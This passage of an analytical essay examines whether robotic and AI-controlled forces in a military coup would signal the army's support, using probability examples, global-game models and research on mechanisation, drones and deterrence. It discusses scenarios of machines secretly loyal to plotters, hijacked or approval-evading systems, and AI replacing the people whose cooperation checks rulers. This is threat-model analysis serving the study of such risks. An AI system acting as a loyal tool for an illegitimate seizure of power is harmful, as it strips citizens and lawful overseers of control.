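UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes later experiments in which people did trust separate sources more, once the researchers had made clear that those sources worked independently. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed participants up to ten social media posts in favour of a claim. Confidence rose about equally at first, then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert and went on rising for those who saw new ones. If officers respond the same way, a second or third robotic column might impress them, but the tenth would add little.

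Yousif and colleagues also found that people properly discount repetition when the information is about something they can perceive directly, such as an event with witnesses. It is unclear whether this applies to a column of robots, because the officer can see the machines himself but has to infer who decided to send them.

An economics experiment comes closer to his problem, because the participants earned money for accuracy and knew exactly how their sources overlapped. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an estimate. One group saw all four, while the other saw the first estimate and its average with each of the other three. The second group could work out the original numbers with simple arithmetic. In one task the estimates were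 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, because many people in the second group counted the 12 several times.

Tripling the payment did not reduce the error, so an officer's high stakes may not protect him from it. But the error almost disappeared when there were only two computers, and most people answered correctly after they had seen both versions of the task. A loyal minister who announced that all the machines were under one colonel's command might correct officers' judgement in a similar way. However, these results come from students guessing at the contents of a container, whose situation is very different from that of brigade commanders in a coup.

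An officer who realizes that the robots don't represent a broad movement also has to consider colleagues who think they do. In the ten-brigade army, the plotters needed four of the eight uncommitted brigades. If four of those commanders make this mistake and join, the coup succeeds, so the other four do better to join too if they foresee this. Tyson and Smith's result about the influence of the least informed would apply here too. Robots could therefore signal consensus even in an army where half of the officers aren't fooled by them.

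### When machines count against the plotters

An officer who sees only robots may also ask where the soldiers are. A coalition with broad support has plenty of soldiers and good reason to show them, whereas a narrow faction may have nothing else to send. If a broad coalition would field robots alone with probability 0.1 and a narrow faction with probability 0.6, seeing only robots cuts the officer's odds of broad support by a factor of six, from 1:4 to 1:24. His belief in broad support falls from 20% to 4%. Plotters who understood this would add soldiers if they had any, which makes the absence of soldiers stronger evidence of narrow support.

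The 0.1 may be too low, because a broad coalition might send machines first for ordinary reasons, such as sparing its soldiers' lives. If it would do so with probability 0.3, the officer's belief falls only to 11%. If the army is already largely robotic, both kinds of plotter might field robots alone equally often, in which case the officer would learn nothing from the absence of soldiers.

His inference therefore depends on how unusual robots are in his army. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes Replicator, an American programme to deploy thousands of autonomous drones, and says that military planners increasingly want weapons to work in interconnected swarms. If armies continue in that direction, robots in the streets will become weaker evidence that the plotters could not find any soldiers, and there will be fewer officers whose beliefs matter.

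### Who owns the machines, and who controls them

Onlookers may be able to tell from the robots' markings which force owns them. If it is the regular army, and onlookers believe that only the high command can authorize the robots' use, they may reasonably conclude that the high command has agreed to the coup, as Niger's did in 2023.

Robots could be better evidence of support than soldiers. A general who approves the release of armed robots into the capital has taken a deliberate step, and he will probably find it harder to plead ignorance than the Turkish conscripts who thought they were on an exercise. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Suppose a country enforced this by requiring three commanders to approve any large deployment, and each would approve with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.2. On seeing the robots,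 the officer would know that all three had approved, and his belief in broad support would rise from 20% to 94%.

That reasoning depends on how reliable the controls are. If the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the plotters, broad or narrow, could get around the approvals, his belief rises only to 57%. He has some reason to worry, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack can disable a country's forces or hand control of them to the attacker. It suggests that the danger could come from foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the systems, or people already in office. A robot with army markings might therefore be controlled by someone who has never served in the army.

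What the machines reveal about support depends on how they are controlled:

| Type of control | Who decided to send them | What an officer could infer if he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Whoever gave the order, plus anyone whose approval he needed | The consent of those people only |
| Remotely operated | A commander, with operators who carried out the order | The commander's consent, and weak evidence of the operators' |
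| Hijacked | An intruder | Nothing about the army's support |

The three would probably look alike to people on the street, and remote operators are out of sight by design. A reader's comment under Duck of Minerva's article imagines operators of riot-control robots who are fewer than the police they replace, easier to monitor through digital records, and concentrated in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could manage them. Such operators might be working under guard, so even an officer who knew they existed could not safely infer that they supported the coup.

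Officers have some ways to find out who controls the machines that aren't available to civilians. A commander whose depot housed the machines knows whether he released them. If he didn't, either somebody went over his head or an intruder has taken control. Officers might also notice whether the machines keep working when radio links fail. Military planners worry that enemies will jam remotely operated weapons, which is one incentive to make weapons autonomous, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

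A commander who learns privately that his robots left without permission cannot tell how many others know. If he announces this on television, he gives every officer evidence that fewer commanders consented to the display than it seemed, and each knows the others have heard it too. The plotters would have to respond quickly, and sending out more robots would not refute him.

### If officers only want to know who will win

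Most of the officers Singh interviewed said they had backed the side they thought likely to win. For such officers, other people's consent matters mainly as a clue to the outcome. If robots can decide the outcome by themselves, these officers may hardly care that robots in the streets show nothing about consent.

Suppose that narrow coups don't always fail, and that broad ones succeed 90% of the time. An officer who sees a 20% chance of broad support reaches his 60% threshold for joining if he thinks a narrow faction would win about 53% of the time. If seeing only robots in the streets lowers his estimate of broad support to 4%, he must put a narrow faction's chances at about 59%. He could therefore conclude from the robots that almost nobody backs the coup and still join it, as long as seeing them also raises his estimate of a narrow faction's chances by about six percentage points.

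The global game that Baker and colleagues use leads to a similar conclusion. In the ten-brigade army, it predicted failure because the plotters needed half of the uncommitted force and the threshold was 40%. If machines under the plotters' control replace one of the eight uncommitted brigades, the plotters need three of the remaining seven, or 43%, and still fail. If machines replace two, the plotters need two of the remaining six, or 33%, and the coup succeeds. No additional officer has agreed to join, but each one knows that the plotters need fewer of his colleagues, and so does everyone else.

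Capozza's view that weapons and position count, not numbers, also favours robots, since an armed robotic force outside the palace would matter a great deal. He expects fence-sitters to pick a side early, because the winners purge the losers. An officer who expected a purge might hurry to join a faction he knew was small.

This is a serious objection to the idea that robots would persuade nobody, and it seems right if the machines are strong enough to beat the loyalists, because a coup then looks more like a battle and signals of support matter less. If the machines are weaker, the officer again has to guess what his colleagues will do. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In Singh's account, those other forces usually stayed out because of what they believed about the rest of the army, so a small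 robotic force might still depend on beliefs that robots are poor at creating.

The officer would also have trouble judging how strong the machines are. He knows roughly what a tank battalion can do in a city, but he has never seen a robotic force try to hold a capital. He might overestimate the machines because they are unfamiliar, or assume they will stop working by evening because nobody will recharge and repair them.

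### A few commanders among the machines

A robotic coup would probably involve some visible people, though the plotters might not need many. Suppose the machines supply most of the force but give the officer no evidence of support. Two commanders from different branches of the armed forces then appear beside them, having decided separately to join. This evidence of consent raises the officer's belief in broad support from 20% to 80%. The example fits Singh's remark about the generals missing from Guaidó's video.

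Timing could matter. If the machines appear alone at dawn and belief falls to 4%, two commanders who join them later raise it to only 40%. A third commander raises it to 73%, enough for an officer with a 60% threshold.

The strength of the signal also depends on who appears. The head of the robotic unit adds almost nothing, because the officer had already assumed that somebody was directing the machines. The same is true of technicians on the plotters' staff. A general from another service adds much more, because he could have stayed away.

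In a force of soldiers and robots, few soldiers would have to act on an order to attack, so reluctance like that of the commanders in Moscow might never come to light. Officers would see that a few generals or other senior people had consented, but they would learn very little about what the ranks thought.

Officers might then learn more from the government's response than from the original display. In Bolivia, Zúñiga's soldiers returned to barracks when a newly appointed army commander ordered them to. If robots obeyed such an order, everyone watching would see that the government still controlled them. If they ignored it, officers would learn that the army's lawful command no longer controlled the robots, though they might still not know who did.

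## What do studies of drones, mechanised armies and robot guards suggest?

The robotic examples use invented probabilities. The nearest real evidence comes from research on subjects other than robotic coups, but it does show how people react when machines replace soldiers. Armies have been replacing manpower with machinery since the First World War, and political scientists have measured whether this makes coups more or less common. Others have studied how governments respond to threats made with drones, which put no pilot at risk.

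### Tanks and the number of coups

Armies with more armour attempt fewer coups, according to *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022), even though tanks outside parliament are the standard image of a coup. The study measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. Its data cover 6,153 country-years between 1979 and 2019, of which 155, or 2.5%, contain at least one coup attempt. Baker and colleagues report a much higher rate, about one in thirteen, partly because their data go back to 1950 and so include decades when coup attempts were more common. Choulis and colleagues note that Powell and Thyne's list has 123 attempts in the 1960s and only 22 in the 2010s.

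In their model, a country whose army has no armoured vehicles has a 3.5% chance of a coup attempt in a given year. With about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a level that only a quarter of the country-years exceed, the chance is 1.8%. For the most mechanised armies, it is about 0.6%. If the risk stayed constant for ten years, a country without armoured vehicles would have a 30% chance of at least one attempt, and one with three vehicles per 100 soldiers a 17% chance.

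Singh's three pictures of a coup lead to different predictions about the effect of armour. If coups are battles, armour should encourage them, because it makes plotters stronger. If they are elections, armour should discourage them, because officers with good equipment have less to complain about. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their armies "toys" for this reason. If they are coordination games, the effect could go either way. A column of tanks might make the coup's success look certain and so discourage resistance. But tanks make the fighting much bloodier if the army splits, which could deter plotters, since they rarely know in advance whether it will.

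Choulis and colleagues favour this last explanation, that plotters don't try because they fear the consequences of failing to coordinate. They add that senior officers usually know how many armoured vehicles each unit has, so plotters with few find it hard to bluff. The effect remains when the model holds military spending constant, which is evidence against the idea that armour simply buys officers' loyalty. The support for their explanation is indirect, because the data record whether a coup took place and not what anyone feared.

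Mechanisation had no detectable effect on whether attempts succeeded. This counts somewhat against the view of coups as battles but doesn't refute it, because loyalists in a mechanised army have tanks too. It is also weak evidence about coordination. If armour deterred only the riskiest attempts, the remaining ones should succeed more often, as in Capozza's argument about plotters who wait for good odds. But armour may also make those attempts harder, and the two effects could cancel out.

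Differences between countries could also explain part of the result. An army's stock of vehicles changes slowly, so Choulis and colleagues, unlike Singh, did not use fixed effects. Their estimate therefore relies heavily on comparing countries that have many armoured vehicles with countries that have few. They control for income, type of government, population and conflict, and the result holds in many further checks, including one that allows the risk of coups to affect mechanisation. But a state that can keep thousands of vehicles running probably has other strengths that these controls miss.

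Including mechanisation also improves the model's predictions only slightly. Choulis and colleagues tested the model on country-years they had not used to fit it. Given one country-year with a coup attempt and one without, the model ranked the one with the attempt as riskier 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% when mechanisation was left out. In three of the ten test runs, the model did better without mechanisation.

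### Would robots deter plotters in the same way?

A robotic army would score extremely high on this measure, because it would have many vehicles and few soldiers. But the vehicles in the data carried crews who could die, so the army's high score would not mean that it would hardly ever attempt a coup.

The commander in the earlier example gets −5 for joining a coup that fails, and joins if he thinks the chance of success is at least 60%. Suppose that in a heavily armoured army a failed coup would also kill many of his men, which lowers that payoff to −8. Joining a failed coup now leaves him 9 points worse off than staying loyal, and his threshold rises to 9/13, or 69%. If the vehicles have no crews, most of his men would survive a failed coup, and the threshold falls back towards 60%. It may not fall all the way to 60%, because armed machines fighting in a capital could still kill civilians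 and wreck the city.

Robots would also make resisting a coup less dangerous for soldiers. The Ghanaian officers Singh describes held back partly to avoid a firefight within their own army, but a loyal commander who can send machines against other machines has less reason to give in. So if robots replace soldiers on both sides, plotters may be more willing to act and loyalists more willing to fight them, which would make coups more like battles.

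Knowing each other's equipment would also help officers less if that equipment were robots. A colonel who knows that a rival brigade has forty tanks knows roughly who must agree before they move, but he may have no idea who can activate forty robots in a depot. The mechanisation study offers no evidence on this, because in all its cases the people who controlled the vehicles were inside them or commanded the men who were.

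### Soldiers whose job is to be at risk

Research on deterrence between states deals more directly with commitment. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, in a passage that *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) quotes. He argued that their deaths would make it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. Such a force, called a tripwire, is too small to stop an attack, but it makes a promise to fight more believable.

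By this reasoning robots make very poor tripwires, because few people would demand a war over wrecked machines. Soldiers seem to be a better signal than robots in a coup as well. Plotters show that they are serious by risking their own men's lives, but they might abandon robots if only equipment were at risk.

But tripwires may not work as well as Schelling thought. According to *The Truth About Tripwires*, archives opened since he wrote show that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no attack to deter. Soldiers' deaths also don't always lead to a wider war. In October 1941 attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and the United States eventually withdrew from both cities.

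An attacker might also expect to win before reinforcements arrive and then be too well placed to dislodge. Plotters who make a fact similarly want resistance to look pointless before loyalists have organised it. For these reasons, *The Truth About Tripwires* concludes that a force deters an attack if it is large enough to change the military balance. It contrasts 1949, when a substantial American force was in South Korea and the North did not attack, with 1950, when only a small one remained and the North invaded. The comparison cannot prove the point, since other things also changed between those years.

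Survey experiments also suggest that the effect of a tripwire is modest. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a preprint, reports that hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad raised Americans' support for escalation only slightly, and more from a wish for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023) found the effect far weaker than many analysts assume. A dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), defends the older view, arguing that nationalism limits a government's choices once its soldiers are in danger.

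People protected by foreign troops also seem to care about the troops' fighting power. *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a review from the Stanford research centre APARC, describes research based on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. That research concluded that a large force or a permanent base makes a country feel safer than a small tripwire force does.

If onlookers in a coup think like these experts, it matters less than Schelling's argument implies that robots put no lives at risk. But the soldiers at risk in a coup belong to the same army as the officers who must decide whether to shoot. A colonel who has to give the order to fire may have trained with them. That gives him a much stronger reason to hold back than an American voter has to demand a war over strangers in Berlin. The tripwire surveys therefore probably understate how much soldiers in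 the street protect plotters, and how much of that protection plotters would lose by sending only robots.

### Can a cheap threat be believable?

A government decides whether to fight partly by comparing what it expects to gain with what the war would cost. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, write the condition as

pv − c > 0,

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it wants and c is the cost of the war. Suppose v is 10 and p is 0.8, so the expected gain is 8. If a war with soldiers would cost 9, a threat to fight is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 3, the government would really go to war, and its opponent has reason to take the threat seriously even though sending the machines to the border was cheap.

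The political scientist Amy Zegart had already argued that threats can work without being costly, challenging the idea that costly signals are the most credible (Zegart 2014). Between 2015 and 2017, she surveyed 259 experienced foreign military officers attending classes at two American military colleges (Stanford News, *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*). She concluded from the survey that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed.

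Zegart argues that wars have become long and inconclusive, so an opponent wants to know whether a state can keep fighting. An expensive ground force shows that a government was willing to start fighting, but its public may tire of the casualties. Drones are cheap enough to keep using for years, and they make precise punishment more certain. Zegart was writing about advanced combat drones still in development, and about their use against an opponent that had none.

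Sterbenz and Trager agree that lower costs make threats more credible, but they disagree that costly signals are disappearing. They argue that a convincing signal has to be costly in proportion to the war it threatens. A strong state can persuade a weak one by moving a few drones, because the war would do the strong state little harm. But if the opponent can bomb the state's cities, the war would be terrible even if the state sent no soldiers to the front. Moving drones to the border then does little to show that the state would fight, and it still has to spend heavily or put lives at risk to be believed. They expect a willingness to risk casualties to become a stronger signal as machines make such risks less necessary.

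A machine might also make a threat more believable by leaving nobody free to back down. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) tested this in survey experiments on the public, using nuclear threats. Respondents found threats backed by an automated system more credible than threats that left the decision to people. Whether automation made the threats more likely to work was less certain, since the difference was not statistically significant in a second, harder test.

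These works differ on what makes a threat credible. In the rows for Schelling and *The Truth About Tripwires*, the answers about machines are inferences, because neither argument was about robots.

| | What makes a threat credible | What this implies about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Lives at risk | Weak signals, because nobody dies |
| *The Truth About Tripwires* | Enough force to change the outcome | Convincing if they are strong enough |
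| Zegart | The ability to keep fighting at low cost | Strong signals against an opponent without drones |
| Sterbenz and Trager | A cost in proportion to the war threatened | Enough against a weak opponent but not a strong one |
| *Out of the Loop Again* | No chance to change one's mind | More credible if automated |

Sterbenz and Trager's condition suggests that, in a coup, robots would be most convincing when loyalists could do little to harm the plotters. Officers would then expect the plotters to carry out their threats, since they would lose almost nothing by doing so. If loyal brigades could still fight back effectively, a display of robots would be much less convincing.

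The comparison with coups fails because the consequences of losing are different. A state that loses some drones in a crisis can back down and replace them, but plotters who fail face prison or execution. Officers therefore have little reason to doubt that a coup's leaders are committed, even if their machines are cheap. They have more reason to wonder whether anybody else is. Unlike a company of robots, a company of soldiers in the square shows that at least some others have accepted a share of the risk.

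Automation has a similar limit. Robots would not visibly hesitate as the soldiers in Moscow did in 1991, which might make the plotters' threats more frightening. But Yazov, one of the plotters, called off the assault there, and a plotter controlling robots could also lose his nerve. Automation would remove doubt about whether the plotters would follow through only if officers believed that nobody could stop the machines. Even then, officers would learn only that the plotters could not back down, not whether the rest of the army supported them.

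### What happens when only a machine is lost

Governments seem to care less about losing a machine than about losing a crew. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that leaders are less likely to escalate after an attack on a drone than after one on a crewed aircraft, and that a drone attack offends the target's honour less. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he drew on war games played by national security professionals, surveys of experts and the public, and historical cases.

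One of Lin-Greenberg's examples is the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. Its pilot, Gary Powers, survived and went to prison, and the two countries' summit collapsed. He thinks the summit would very likely have continued if the plane had been a drone. This is a guess, but more recent events fit it. According to MIT News, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones that Russia flew into their territory in 2025, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. The crews may explain the difference, but so may the much greater value of a fighter jet. The war games are better evidence because they can keep the rest of the situation the same.

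The Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, a review of the book, adds that decision-makers often see shooting down a drone as a low-risk way to show displeasure. If loyal officers felt the same during a coup, they might destroy a robot at a roadblock even though they would never fire on a conscript. Other officers would then see that somebody was resisting, which could hurt the plotters badly. Destroying an unattended robot takes less courage than the loyal battalion's stand in the earlier example, so it would be weaker evidence against the coup, but many more units could do it.

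People are also tempted to use force more often when they can use machines. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (CNAS, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment that compared how experts and the public viewed using force with drones and with crewed aircraft. Almost 70% of respondents were willing to send drones into contested territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that leaders will use force in more situations when they have drones. Sterbenz and Trager predict that states with autonomous weapons will make threats over smaller issues, because they would lose less by pursuing them.

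Something similar could happen with coups. If robots make coups easier to attempt, some groups that would not otherwise have tried may do so, and these are more likely to be narrow factions than broad coalitions. Before seeing anything in the street, the officer in the earlier example puts the odds that a coup has broad support at 1 to 4, or 20%. If narrow attempts became twice as common and broad ones stayed as common as before, those odds would fall to 1 to 8, or 11%. This is speculative, since none of these studies looked at coups, and it would be the opposite of the effect found for tanks, which is to make coups rarer.

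### Ordinary people facing robots

Research on how the public responds to robots mainly covers whether people approve of a machine and whether they do what it tells them. Neither directly shows whether civilians, who are most of the people in a capital during a coup, would take robots in the streets as a sign of the army's support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), for example, looks at public support for military AI in nine countries and how it relates to general attitudes towards AI. Someone who wants his country's army to have robots might still be appalled to see them outside parliament, and disliking robots might not stop a person from assuming that the army had sent them.

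Robot guards raise a similar difficulty. An experiment can show whether people stop when a robot at a door tells them to, but they may stop because they fear it, want to avoid a fuss, or assume that whoever runs the building put it there. In an office or a shopping centre, that assumption is usually correct. During a coup, people disagree about whether whoever controls the robot has the right to give orders. High compliance with a robot guard in a shopping centre therefore would not show that people accept a robot's authority during a coup.

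It would show even less about what they think the army wants. A civilian who leaves a square when a police robot orders him out might believe that every general supports the plotters, or that only one does. He leaves either way, so the experimenter cannot tell which he believes. Any obedience experiment has the same limit with officers, who may follow a machine's instructions for an hour while they phone colleagues to find out who sent it.

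### Judging a state and judging an army

The research on threats between states also usually treats each state as a single actor, a limitation that better surveys of the same kind would not remove. When American drones appear near a border, the other government needs to judge whether the United States is willing to fight, but seldom whether the drone unit's commander agrees with the rest of the American armed forces. In a coup, officers do need to know whether a unit's commander agrees with the rest of the army, because the army may be divided and each officer is trying to work out how.

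A drone can therefore be a credible signal in Zegart's sense without giving officers any information about consent. Her respondents were experienced officers, so they came closest to the people whose beliefs matter in a coup, but they were judging what a foreign state would do. The mechanisation study does concern coups, but each observation covers a country in a given year, and the study has no data on what any officer believed.

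Researchers could test the question directly with similar methods. They could give officers an account of a coup in an invented country, varying only what appears in the capital. Some would read about five brigades of soldiers, others about an equally strong robotic force, and others about the same robots accompanied by two commanders from different services. Each officer would then estimate what share of the armed forces backed the plotters, what share his colleagues would guess, and how likely the coup was to succeed.

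The question about colleagues is essential, because an officer who isn't fooled by the robots may still join the coup if he expects others to be fooled. Asking separately whether the coup would succeed would show whether the robots had changed his view of the army or only of who would win. Zegart's survey suggests that researchers can recruit enough officers for such a study. But the officers would be answering in a classroom, without the risk of being executed for choosing the wrong side.

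## Would a visibly robotic seizure meet more resistance?

If an officer decides that the robots outside parliament are no evidence of the army's support, he might resist, because he now thinks the plotters are few. He might also submit, because the robots could win without anyone's support, whatever he does. Civilians face a similar choice with less information and no weapons, and conclusions about officers may not apply to them. Most of the reasoning about both groups is inference.

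### Can plotters do without supporters?

Forethought makes the strongest case that people would submit. Even dictators depend on other people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power around because those people can refuse. AI that could do all of these jobs would remove that dependence. A head of state whose military machines put his orders above the law would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing illegal orders.

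The argument also applies to the months after the seizure. Strikes and civil disobedience hurt a government by withholding work and cooperation it needs, so they might achieve little if AI workers could replace the people taking part. The new rulers could even replace the people who had helped them.

Davidson, who wrote the report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, told Filan that after one coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction was so widespread that the military government ended up handing power back to a more democratic one. He said that soldiers belong to the society they rule, and that Ghana could not function well unless other groups cooperated. But he thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace those groups.

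His remark that 10% of a robotic army could be enough concerns machines secretly loyal to the plotters, and whether it holds depends heavily on what the other 90% do. If they do nothing, the plotters' 10% is the only active force. If a quarter of that 90% defend the government, the plotters' 10% faces 22.5% of the army.

All this assumes a great deal about the technology. Forethought describes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it said these capabilities were far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. Most of its military scenarios also require armed forces to have widely adopted autonomous weapons.

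Robots could become able to fight for coup plotters years before they can run a country's ports, hospitals and power stations, because holding a few streets and buildings is a much smaller job. In the meantime, the plotters would still need people to run these services. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but even cheap robots could not replace these workers until they were able to do the jobs.

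### Adding robots to the game

Robots may also help plotters when they are too weak to win alone, and the global game can illustrate by how much. In the original game, a coup succeeds if the government's strength θ is at most b/(b + k), where b is an officer's gain from joining a successful coup and k is his loss from joining a failed one. Now give the plotters robots worth a share r of the army. Officers have to supply only the remaining θ − r, so the coup succeeds if

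θ ≤ r + b/(b + k).

If b and k are both 1, robots with r = 0.2 raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. A government with a strength of 0.6, which would have survived without the robots, falls. One with a strength of 0.15 falls even if no officer joins, because the robots alone are enough.

But b, an officer's expected reward if the coup succeeds, may not stay at 1. Ordinary plotters will still need their officers after the coup, while plotters with a robotic army may not. If success is worth 1 to an officer when the plotters keep him and −0.5 when they discard him, and he thinks the two are equally likely, b is 0.25. With the same robots, the threshold is then 0.2 + 0.25/1.25, or 0.4, which is lower than it would be with no robots.

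The table shows the thresholds for robotic forces of different sizes, with k = 1. The last column gives the reward below which the plotters would do better without the robots.

| Robotic force r | Threshold if b stays at 1 | Threshold if b falls to 0.25 | Robots backfire if b falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Never |

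A faction whose robots are worth a tenth of the army loses by using them if officers think their reward has fallen by more than a third. If the robots are worth half the army, the faction cannot lose by using them, however far officers think their reward has fallen.

The formula treats robots as an addition to the army. If they replaced soldiers instead, humans would make up only 80% of the force at r = 0.2. The threshold would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when b = 1 and 0.36 when b = 0.25, so the robots could still backfire.

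It also assumes that officers know how strong the robots are. If they all believe r is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, they join only against governments weaker than about 0.6, and the robots' extra strength doesn't help the coup. If they all believe r is 0.3, the coup can succeed against governments as strong as 0.8. Unless the robots can win alone, how strong officers believe they are matters more than their actual strength. Plotters therefore have a reason to display the robots, even if the display is no evidence of the army's support.

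Nobody can yet fit this game to past coups, as Baker and colleagues could with theirs, because none of those coups has a value of r to measure.

### Would officers expect the plotters to discard them?

Officers have reason to distrust a new ruler even without robots. Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, build on research showing that dictators purge elites after coups. They argue that rulers who came to power in a coup weigh costs and benefits when choosing whom to remove. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a coup temporarily makes it harder for elites to coordinate against whoever holds power afterward, giving him an opening to remove those who might threaten him later.

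Robots would probably make such purges easier and safer for the ruler. A ruler who dismisses a tank commander usually has to find a replacement the crews will obey, and other commanders may turn against him in the meantime. If robots supply the force, he needs fewer commanders and has less to fear from the ones he dismisses. Officers can work this out before the coup.

Plotters could offer larger rewards, but these are worth little to someone who doubts he will keep his place long enough to collect them. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) describes members of an autocrat's inner circle who want to keep the benefits he gives them but may back a challenger who promises more. Their choice then depends partly on how sure they are of keeping their place. If an officer's present position is worth 1 and the plotters promise him 2, the offer is worth 1.6 to him if he is 80% sure of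 keeping the new position. If he is only 40% sure, it is worth 0.8, and he is better off staying where he is.

Fear can also push officers towards the plotters. In Capozza's model, fence-sitters hurry to join the coup to avoid a purge, so a reputation for savagery helps the plotters. It helps only up to a point, because purging also harms whoever does it. Beyond that point, the junta is too feared to be worth joining. At the extreme, nobody attempts a coup, because terror has made the state worthless.

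Capozza's purges fall on the losers, whereas an officer who fears the robots expects to suffer even if he is on the winning side. The difference matters because b is the gap between his payoffs from joining and from staying loyal when the coup succeeds. If being discarded is as bad as the disbanding that the militia commander feared, the officer gets −1 for joining a successful coup and −2 for staying loyal, and he needs to be about 86% sure of success before he joins, as the commander did. If the plotters would also execute anyone who stayed loyal, lowering that payoff from −2 to −7, the gap grows from 1 to 6. He then needs to be only 50% sure of success to join, even though he expects the plotters to discard him afterwards.

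Robots therefore reduce b only if officers expect the plotters to treat supporters and opponents almost alike. Capozza makes the related point that indiscriminate terror topples regimes, while selective terror protects them. Replacing the whole officer corps with machines would be indiscriminate in roughly this sense, since officers would lose their jobs whether or not they had joined the coup.

Even then, refusing to join is different from fighting. A fall in b keeps officers in their barracks, and Davidson's scenario requires nothing more of the forces outside the plot. But an officer who expects to lose his command whatever he does has a reason to use it while he still can, which could turn abstention into resistance. Unlike private discontent with a president, this grievance could become common knowledge without officers having to ask each other about it, because they can all see that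 the machines threaten their careers. This is probably the best reason to expect an army to put up more resistance to robots than to soldiers. It is much weaker if the plotters present the machines as equipment for the army to command, or if most officers think that fighting them is hopeless.

### How crowds have stopped soldiers

Civilians do not always oppose coups. Excluding thwarted conspiracies, about 13% of the coups in Baker and colleagues' data are labelled "popular", and people who stayed at home may have quietly approved of others. Some civilians also help bring coups about. In Argentina, strikes against Isabel Perón's government brought military and business elites together before the 1976 coup. A population that hates its government might well welcome robots that removed it.

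When civilians do resist a coup, much of their power comes from soldiers' reluctance to hurt them. The tank crews who let Yeltsin climb onto one of their vehicles in Moscow showed this reluctance, and the CAPSAT soldiers in Madagascar went further and joined the crowd. Even in Turkey, the people around a tank could tell a misled conscript that he was taking part in a coup.

These cases show that contact with a crowd can change what soldiers do. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians of coups seldom write much about protests that troops quickly disperse.

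Crowds can benefit even when each soldier is only slightly reluctant. If 20 company commanders each have a 5% chance of refusing to fire on civilians, and they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them refuses. The crowd and the other companies may then see the refusal. If one person controls all the robots and is as reluctant as each commander, the chance of a refusal is 5%.

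### Would robots enrage people or frighten them?

A crowd has no way to win over a robot. Anger at seeing machines in charge of their city might bring more people out, or people might stay at home because they expect no mercy. The global game can describe this choice if θ now stands for the strength of the plotters' new regime, b for what a citizen gains by joining a successful uprising, and k for what he loses by joining a failed one.

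Suppose that, with ordinary soldiers, every 10% of citizens who turn out bring over troops worth another 5%. The uprising then needs only two-thirds as many people. If b and k are both 1, it can bring down regimes with a strength of up to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If robots replace the soldiers, there are no troops to defect, and that limit falls to 0.5. For anger to make up the difference, b would have to triple. If people also feared robots more, so that k doubled, b would have to rise sixfold.

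On these numbers, the loss of potential defectors is hard to offset with anger alone, but people might also fear robots less than soldiers. Davidson told Filan that a president with a robotic army would probably show no more force than he needed, because he would want people to keep seeing his leadership as legitimate, and that his drones would make protesters go home, probably without shooting everyone. If people expected this, they might be more willing to face a drone than a nervous conscript with live ammunition. With b at 1, a fall in k to one-third would bring the threshold back to 0.75 without any extra anger. But machines that can clear a square without killing anyone would also strengthen the regime, so a larger crowd might achieve no more than a smaller one did before.

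Civilians, like loyal officers at a roadblock, may also be more willing to attack a machine than to attack a conscript. That could make resistance more physical, and some robots might be destroyed, but this would not make the others less likely to fire.

Protesters could still appeal to the people behind the machines, such as operators, technicians and the officers who authorise their use. These people would be few, so the plotters could guard them easily but would struggle to replace them. If a dozen specialists keep the machines running, even two or three resignations could be serious.

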